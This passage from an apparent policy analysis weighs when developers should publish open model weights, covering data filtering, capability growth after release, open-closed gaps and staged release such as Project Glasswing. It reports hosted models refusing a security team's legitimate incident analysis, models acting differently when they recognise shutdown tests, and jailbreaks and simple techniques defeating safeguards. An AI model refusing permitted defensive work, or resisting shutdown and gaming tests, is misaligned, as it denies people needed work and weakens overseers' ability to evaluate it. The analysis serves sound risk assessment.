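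Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive or obey harmful requests from almost anything. Among the risk areas in DeepSeek's policy, filtering is therefore most promising for chemical and biological harm, and much less likely to help with manipulation or loss of control. Hacking is a difficult case because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing one.

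How a developer filters also matters. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and hadn't had its biology data cut in this way. Before giving credit for filtering, a policy should require a test showing that the model lacks the ability the filtering was meant to remove.

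### Later results and the cost of filtering

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

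Performance fell slightly in neighbouring parts of biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. The practical loss may be larger than this suggests, because the missing knowledge can itself be valuable, for example to someone developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus. The developer can offer those users a hosted version with the knowledge left in, but they lose the privacy and local control that made open weights attractive.

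Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical material and trained the model against medical knowledge as it learned everything else. A billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning material to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

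Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and remove that part before release. This suits models like Inkling, which consist of many sections called experts and use only a few at a time. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to move hazardous knowledge into extra experts after a model's main training. When researchers removed these experts from three open-weight models, hazardous ability fell substantially and general ability hardly changed. These models also regained less of the knowledge under standard fine-tuning than models treated with other methods. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers.

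A related method does the separating during training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the method's main advantage is that it can tolerate labeling mistakes. The paper cites an experiment in which the method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. Ordinary filtering fails in that situation because the model learns from the half they missed.

These results are promising, but the models tested were mostly small. Inkling is about 140 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and several of the experiments removed medical knowledge as a stand-in because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

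### Whether reasoning restores what was filtered

A sufficiently capable model might infer the knowledge filtered out of its training data from the data that remains. If so, filtering would fail for powerful models, where it is most needed.

Thinking Machines treats this as an open question. It hopes that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials worked. A model can't deduce these from general principles because they have to be discovered by experiment. But Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred facts from scattered hints in their training data, and note that there is still no reliable theory of which abilities emerge from which data.

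Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, which is mildly encouraging. This doesn't settle the matter, because their models were far too small to do much reasoning. The models that OpenAI and others now use for mathematical research can derive results that no one had written down, so it would be unwise to assume that they can't work out information that was filtered from their training data.

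Developers can test this directly by giving the filtered model plenty of time to reason, a search tool and relevant scientific papers, then checking whether its performance gets closer to the unfiltered version's. If it closes most of the gap, the filter should count for little in the release decision, however well it resisted fine-tuning.

### Abilities that grow after release

Each of these tests measures what people can get from the model with the methods available at the time, but those methods improve after publication while the weights stay the same.

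Better software around a model is one way its capabilities can grow after release. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was often because it misjudged how long a tool would take, used tools clumsily or gave up on a good approach too soon. OpenAI's extra training didn't fix these problems, but a later program might do so without altering the weights, by managing the model's time and dividing the work among several copies.

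Repeated attempts also get cheaper as hardware improves. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many failures would probably expose an attacker working on a live system, but someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can fail in private.

A test that allows too little computing can also miss an ability entirely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tracks how success changes as the computing budget for each task grows. Newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, and on most benchmarks they reached higher scores at the largest budget tested. A developer that stops a test early may record a zero for a task the model could do with more time. More computing doesn't always help, though, as choosing among many gpt-oss answers by vote didn't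 improve its biology scores.

Outsiders can also improve an open-weight model by training it on a newer model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that four open-weight models improved substantially on chemical weapons tasks after training on a closed model's answers. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, improved even more when trained on answers from a newer closed model, closing about 71% of its original gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta could not have included this training in its release tests because the newer model didn't exist yet.

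A developer that hosts its model can repeat its tests as methods improve and act on the results, but one that releases the weights has to allow for those improvements before release.

### How much to allow for later tools

Developers can estimate how much a model's capabilities will grow after release by applying today's fine-tuning methods and tools to several models that have been public for a while, then comparing the results with tests from the time of release. A company with no older models of its own can use other developers' open weights.

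Suppose three older models gained 6, 9 and 14 points within two years of release. A new model scores 62 after worst-case fine-tuning, and the red line is 80. Adding the largest past gain gives 76, so the developer can publish. If the new model had scored 70, the total would be 84 and the developer should wait. Adding the average gain of about 10 points to 70 would put the model almost exactly on the line, but an average is a poor guide when the developer can't correct an underestimate.

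An allowance based on the largest past gain could still be too small. A new training method might bring a bigger jump than any on record, as happened when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. But allowing for every possible future improvement would rule out publishing anything useful. The policy should allow for improvements over a set period, such as two years, and explain the choice. By the end of that period, defenders may have closed the relevant gaps, or stronger open models may have made this one less important. Neither is certain, so the choice of period is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept.

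This allowance is the part of the safety margin that covers later tools, so the policy shouldn't add it a second time.

The developer also has to repeat the tests if the model changes before release. Tse and colleagues would require this after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or release route. OpenAI ran its study on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which is reasonable as long as the remaining changes are small. A policy could put the requirements like this:

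> "Before publishing weights, we test the final model without service-level safeguards, with refusals removed, and after fine-tuning by a team with the skills, time and budget of [named attacker]. We then take the worst result and add the largest gain we have found by retesting older models with current tools. If the total crosses a red line, we do not publish the weights."

Retesting should continue after publication, to warn defenders and improve the estimate for the next model.

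### Signs of an inadequate test

A test can find no danger because the model is safe or because the testers didn't try hard enough. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Some testing failures are visible in the results, though.

If the version that is supposed to refuse nothing still turns down requests, the developer hasn't measured the model's full ability. If the model was still improving when the team ran out of time, the final score isn't its worst case. The hacking result for gpt-oss is harder to interpret because fine-tuning barely helped. The model may have been near its limit, or the training may have been poor. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four points, which makes the first explanation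 more plausible.

A test that every model fails can't show which one is more dangerous. On OpenAI's simulated networks, for example, all the models scored 0% without hints. Shortcuts can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where random guessing would give 25%. They removed questions that models could answer without reading them. A developer that skips this step may wrongly conclude that its filter has failed, or that two very different models are equally capable.

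Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Concordia AI saw this often in its shutdown tests of DeepSeek's model and advises caution in interpreting the results. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low. Checking the model's written reasoning helps identify such cases, but that reasoning may leave out some of what affects the answer.

Outsiders sometimes expose the problem after release. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that an old, public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could have tried it before publishing the weights. Missing a new attack would be more forgivable, but a policy should still require the developer to record the attack and add it to the next round of tests.

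Developers can also check the testing team's skill before trusting its results. They can give the team the original version of an older open-weight model that outsiders have since made more dangerous, without revealing the outsiders' methods. If the team can't make the model nearly as dangerous as the outsiders did, its failure to find danger in the new model is very weak evidence that the new model is safe. The developer should then treat the test as inconclusive and withhold the weights until a stronger team has tried.

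## Estimating what withholding the weights would achieve

When tests show that a model is dangerous, its developer can still doubt that keeping the weights private would help. If a rival is about to publish an equally good model, attackers will use that one instead. Uren (2026) made this case in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier, so Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners no longer mattered much.

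This was premature. The best open-weight model that month was GLM-5.2. CAISI found that it earned 21% of the points on a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. A more comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, did not arrive until four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Attackers usually get a new ability eventually, but defenders can use even a short delay to repair their systems. The value of withholding the weights therefore depends on whom it delays and for how long.

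### When someone else will publish anyway

The delay from withholding the weights depends on how far ahead the developer is. Suppose open-weight models match the best closed ones after about six months. If the developer's model is ahead of everyone else's, withholding the weights would delay public access to a model that good by about six months. If its model only equals a closed one that came out two months ago, the delay is about four months. If people can already download an equally good model, withholding the weights achieves almost nothing.

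The futility argument is therefore weakest for the leading companies. The gap exists largely because they keep their weights private, and if OpenAI published Astra, most of it would close that day. When a leading company says "someone else will publish this anyway," that other release is still months away, and the company's own release would make the same capabilities available immediately.

The argument is much stronger for a company in the middle of the pack. Suppose four rivals have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In the other 59% of cases, a fifth company that withheld its own model would only delay public access until the first rival published.

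Hedlin (2026) makes a national version of the argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, saying that if the United States gives up on open weights, less safe Chinese models will spread everywhere. Hedlin wants the US government to pay for open-weight models that meet safety criteria, and American researchers to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from them. This is a reasonable case for publishing safer models, and companies and researchers might well choose them. But attackers can always pick the least safe model available, so a safe American model wouldn't stop them from using a dangerous Chinese one. Hedlin's argument also doesn't require any company to publish its most dangerous model.

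### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in these abilities. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

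The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level and attempted five times each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than tasks.

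The July estimate left out the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April, which no open model had yet matched. Kimi K3 didn't match it either. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On the exploit test, it gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

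Its successor came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability that anyone can download has increased, so an attacker can do more with open weights in December 2026 than in July.

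Other groups use broader measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking ability. Mozilla compares the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
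|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of these estimates measure the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had scored higher by 3 December, so Raschka counted the gap up to that date, which made it 93 days.

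The 64-day figure understates what withholding achieved because it counts only from the release of the best closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched. Kimi K3.1 Pro had also passed weaker closed models that had been out for longer. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in early June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to pass that score, the wait was 148 days. The figure also omits closed models that no open model has matched yet, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. To estimate how long withholding will delay an equally capable open model, a developer should measure how long each past closed model stayed ahead of open ones.

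The choice of test matters at least as much. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a general index, whereas CAISI found its general ability similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Clark (2026) suspected in *Import AI 465* that this had happened with Kimi K3, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because benchmarks become dated.

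The gap between models may be wider in hacking than in general ability because of how some companies train their models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation fits the scores but depends on an unproven allegation. If it is right, a host's filters slow down imitators as well as attackers, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up both effects.

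Trend lines are a poor guide to the next gap between open and closed models. In June, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended the trend on one general index and forecast that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a gap of three months using a related index. Dborin had presented the forecast as a joke, pointing out that the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but there is no particular reason to expect the trends to continue.

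For hacking, a gap of four to seven months is a reasonable planning range. These estimates compare only models that the public can use, so the gap to the companies' unreleased models is longer. None of the recent measurements covers biology, so a developer would have to do its own comparison there.

### Three groups with different alternatives

A gap between two models doesn't show when any particular person gets access to one. A spy agency might steal the weights within weeks, while a small hospital might wait for years because it can't afford a hosted model or isn't eligible for one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this difference, with three groups of users:

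- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as governments and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release.
- **Defenders** are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software. They can look for substitutes too, but often have fewer ways of getting them.
- **Opportunists** have few resources and would misuse a powerful model mainly if it were easy to get.

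Commey gives each of the first two groups a substitution rate, λ, for how quickly its members find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the weights. The rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which Commey chose as illustrations and did not estimate from data. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt).

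Under Proposition 1 in the paper, withholding gives attackers more time with the ability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. Commey discounts later years at a rate of 0.35 a year. A group's discounted time with access, as a share of what it would have if the developer published at once, is then λ/(λ + 0.35), where λ is the yearly rate at which the group finds substitutes. This share is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. The difference is small, but it favors attackers, whom the policy is meant to hold back.

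### What release adds for each group

Proposition 2 gives the amount a release would have added by a given date, t. If the model is equally useful to everyone, release adds the model's full usefulness multiplied by e^(−λt), the chance that a person wouldn't have found a substitute by then.

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
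| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly all |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly all |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | Nearly all |

After one year, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have had a substitute anyway, so release adds only 39% of the model's usefulness to them on average. It adds 50% for defenders, because fewer of them would have had a substitute. Opportunists gain nearly all of the model's usefulness, because Commey assumes they have almost no other source.

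With these rates, defenders lose their lead at one year if the model is at least 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defence. The lead also depends on attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders do. If the rates are instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds nearly four times as much for attackers as for defenders.

The last column of the table doesn't fit the measured gaps very well. If a rival publishes an equal model after six months, opportunists can download it too. Commey's model leaves out shared events like this one, because each group finds its substitutes independently. They are easy to add, though. Treat 0.95 and 0.70 as covering only private routes, such as theft, and suppose that a public substitute arrives after exactly half a year. The average delay for sophisticated attackers is then:

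(1 − e^(−0.95 × 0.5)) / 0.95 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months

The same calculation gives a delay of 5.1 months for defenders and the full six months for opportunists. These delays are much closer together than in Commey's version. When a public substitute is only months away, withholding delays everyone by nearly the same amount, so the decision depends more on what each group would do with those months than on who has better private routes.

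Withholding weights can delay opportunists even after an equally good model is available to download, because they may be unable to run it. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips for running Kimi K3, and most small-time criminals don't have that hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. An opportunist without rented hardware or a hosted copy might therefore wait several more months for a model they can run.

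### How the weights on harm and benefit reverse the answer

Release can be a bad idea even if defenders gain more than attackers, because the developer also has to judge how much good a defender does with the model and how much harm each kind of attacker does. Commey multiplies each group's gain by a factor for that good or harm, then adds a penalty for irreversibility to the harm. The table's one-year gains come from Commey's rates, but the factors are invented.

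| Weight on defenders | Weight on sophisticated attackers | Weight on opportunists | Irreversibility cost | Benefit | Harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | Publish |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | Withhold |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.59 | Publish |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.09 | Withhold |

The answer changes in every row, although the substitution rates stay the same. In the second row, opportunists are weighted only a fifth as heavily as sophisticated attackers, which is enough to reverse the decision. The break-even weight is only 0.11 because opportunists gain far more from a release than anyone else.

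Commey counts irreversibility as a one-time loss, separate from the yearly harm of continuing misuse. This loss arises because nobody can recall the copies, for example when people discover a danger after release. It could also include the lost option value of waiting. Commey's main example sets the loss at 0.38 for weights with default safeguards and 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions. Hosted access has no such loss in that example, but Commey also tests cases where it does, since someone could break into the provider or a government could seize it.

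Proposition 3 shows how this cost affects the futility argument. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less withholding achieves against them, so there may be a rate above which publishing is better. To find it, start with the case where attackers could never get a substitute, and let *d* be how much worse publishing is than hosted access in that case. Let *h* be the harm that attackers with the ability do each year. With Commey's discount rate, the threshold is:

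θ = 0.35 × *d* / *h*

λ* = 0.35 × θ / (1 − θ)

Suppose *h* is 1 and *d* is 2 before counting irreversibility. In this table, 0.38 is the cost from Commey's main example, 0.90 is the highest Commey considers for weights with default safeguards, and zero is only for comparison.

| Irreversibility cost | Threshold rate | Publishing is better if attackers' average wait is under |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 a year | 15 months |
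| 0.38 | 1.75 a year | 7 months |
| 0.90 | None | Never |

Commey's attackers wait about 13 months on average for a substitute. Publishing is therefore better if the loss from irreversibility is set at 0, and worse if it is set at 0.38. At 0.90, θ is above 1 and there is no threshold, so withholding is better however quickly attackers find substitutes, because of the other harms it prevents. Publishing can also be better however slowly they find them, if its benefits are large enough.

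The futility argument is most convincing when the main threat is a government that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights then does not hinder that government and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But publishing is still better only if the yearly gains in defence and other benefits, minus the extra misuse by opportunists, exceed the discount rate multiplied by the irreversibility cost. With Commey's figures, that product is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13 a year.

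### Which policy wins in the simulation

Commey compares four policies: hosted access only, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, and immediate release of the weights with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. The full simulation penalizes large gaps between attackers and defenders disproportionately. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and recorded the best policy for each. Two further runs used narrower and wider ranges.

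| Policy | Share of wins, narrow ranges | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Weights with default safeguards | – | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Weights with minimal restrictions | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The period for selected defenders won the remaining 31.3% in the main run. Every policy won for some inputs in all three runs. The percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Hosted access wins about four times as often with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones only because the wide ranges allow more extreme inputs.

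In this simulation, the amount of misuse by opportunists affects the case for withholding the weights much more than how quickly attackers find substitutes relative to defenders. Hosted access wins 2.5% of cases when misuse by opportunists is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. As attackers' substitution relative to defenders' goes from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, hosted access's share falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. The debate about futility, however, is mostly about how soon governments and rivals will have the same ability.

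Commey kept some assumptions fixed, including the discount rate and the ranking of policies by general benefit, in which open weights always bring at least as much benefit as hosted access. Different assumptions would give different shares.

### Evidence on attackers and defenders

There is fairly good evidence that open-weight models can help with an attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what a hacker with few resources could do with GLM-5.3. The model worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six releases in a row, for about $1,000 of computing each, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

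This was harder than the price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including setting up the test, and a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on another flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall.

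Running costs are falling too. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Default safeguards did little to offset the lower costs. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build exploits when the request didn't sound malicious. Such safeguards probably deter only the most careless opportunists.

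These are all tests, and they don't measure how many people use open-weight models to commit crimes they couldn't have committed otherwise. The best-documented harm is still the use of modified image generators to make sexual images of children. Most of the people who do this are presumably opportunists in Commey's sense, since they need a ready-made tool and little skill. The same pattern may not hold for hacking or biological weapons, which take more skill even with a model's help.

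The clearest example of defensive use comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Commey, the company's security team first asked hosted models to help analyse the break-in, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

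The case shows that hosted safeguards can block defenders when they urgently need a model. A vetted copy that the company had obtained in advance would have worked as well, so the case doesn't show that the weights had to be public. Keeping weights private also doesn't prevent every attack, since the intrusion came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI research model in a test with reduced safeguards. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work or how much longer the analysis would have taken without GLM-5.2.

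Anthropic's partners also found thousands of vulnerabilities with a closed model, so defenders don't always need open weights. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes flaws found by AI to the people who can fix them, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly fixes followed. Without them, neither side can show whether broad access protects more systems than it endangers.

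### What a developer can estimate

A developer can measure some of the inputs to this decision fairly well, but others are mostly guesswork.

| Input | How a developer could estimate it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best open-weight model | Test both models in the same way | Fairly good |
| Time until a public substitute | Measure how long past closed models stayed ahead in the same risk area | Moderate |
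| Defenders' access to substitutes | Ask them about cost and eligibility, and count refusals of legitimate work | Moderate, if the developer collects the data |
| Sophisticated attackers' access to substitutes | Security tests and intelligence reports | Poor |
| Number of opportunists and the harm they do | Abuse on hosted services, and past open releases | Poor |
| Cost of irreversibility | Scenarios of what could go wrong later | Mostly a judgement about values |

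Abuse on a hosted service is an imperfect guide to the number of opportunists, because filters and account bans drive some of them away. The developer can still use it to see what people try to do and roughly how many keep trying after a refusal.

Some of the most important inputs have the worst evidence, so a single best estimate of the overall benefit or harm would be misleading. Calculating the value at which each guess would change the decision is more useful. In the first row of the weights table, for example, publishing is better only if opportunists matter less than 0.11 times as much as sophisticated attackers. The assessors may not know the true figure, but they can discuss whether it is likely to be that low. If they can't rule out either answer, the calculation hasn't settled the question, and they should say so when they pass it on for a decision.

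## Releasing in stages before publishing weights

A developer that can't tell whether publishing a model would do more good than harm can widen access gradually and learn from each step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator with 1.5 billion weights. It announced the model on 14 February but published only a small version with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

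OpenAI used the time between releases to study GPT-2 with outside researchers. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing on a 10-point scale. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so people found the largest only slightly more credible than the second largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

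Some researchers accused OpenAI of frightening the public to get attention, and complained that nobody could check its claims while it kept the model to itself. The delay also didn't stop others from releasing similar models. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have prevented it or GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals.

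OpenAI released a different size of model at each stage, and it couldn't take back any of them. The advantage was that outsiders could fine-tune the smaller weights and show what might happen with the larger ones. More recent plans mostly widen access to a single model, which is easier to reverse but reveals less about what people will do with the weights.

### What each stage is for

Thinking Machines proposed such a plan in July 2026. It begins with hosted access for a few defenders and can end with open weights, much as security researchers warn a software company privately before publicising a flaw.

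| Stage | What the developer can learn | Risk it adds | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Which flaws the model finds in real systems, and how long repairs take | A recipient misuses its account or leaks a list of unrepaired flaws | Yes, except for what recipients have already found |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | What the model can do after further training | Customers train away refusals or add harmful skills | Yes, because custom versions stay on the provider's servers |
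| Weights for vetted researchers | How the safeguards work inside the model, and how easily they come off | Somebody leaks a copy | Only if every recipient deletes its copy |
| Monitored public access | What ordinary users and criminals try to do with the model | Many more people look for ways round the safeguards | Mostly, though not the harm already done |
| Open weights | How people alter the model, if they publish their versions or report back | Anyone can use the model without the host's controls | No |

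Thinking Machines believes hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, because customers can use their own data and training methods. It sells such a service, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

The company compares giving researchers the weights to crash-testing cars. Researchers can examine the model's internals and study how it fails before the public depends on it. The table puts this stage before monitored public access, but sharing weights is harder to reverse, so a cautious developer might swap the two. The developer could also let researchers study the weights on its own machines, which would keep most of the scientific benefit without giving them copies.

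Defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for the risks it poses, but each group that gets access also includes people who might misuse it. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly because lessons from an old model may not help defenders against its successor.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented example of a release stage that gives defenders access first. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The partners build or maintain software that much of the internet relies on, so one fix can protect many other organisations. Anthropic wasn't preparing to publish the model's weights, but a developer preparing to publish its own could use the same approach.

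The partners found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Repairs were slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

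By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share may rise. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate, with 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and another 1,654 marked as duplicates.

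According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the higher figure covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, while the lower one covers only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Outside security firms had checked only about 17% of the findings, so dividing the fixes by all 37,966 makes the project look worse than it was. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post.

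Some of the criticism is fair, though. In one group of flaws, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November post, found 18 flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing the fixes partners made to their own products, and those fixes may be the project's largest benefit.

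The most important measure of a staged release is how much defenders repaired before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August. In early September, according to Garrity, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings. With a head start of nearly five months, defenders had therefore made about 421 known repairs to open-source software, plus an unknown number to the partners' own products.

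Companies can usually repair their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic service that uses a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A developer with little time before publishing weights should therefore prioritise organisations that can write a fix and deliver it to users themselves. It should also pay for help with the open-source projects that can't, since otherwise the extra reports will mostly add to their backlog.

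Anthropic has since widened access. By June it was expanding the project beyond the first partners, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October it merged the project with another programme to create three tiers of access.

### How long a defender-first window should last

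A defender-first window works if defenders deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey writes this condition as:

T_P < min(T_S, τ)

T_P is the time a defender takes to deploy protection, T_S is the time a sophisticated attacker takes to find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance of success is:

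P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the attacker when neither has a deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

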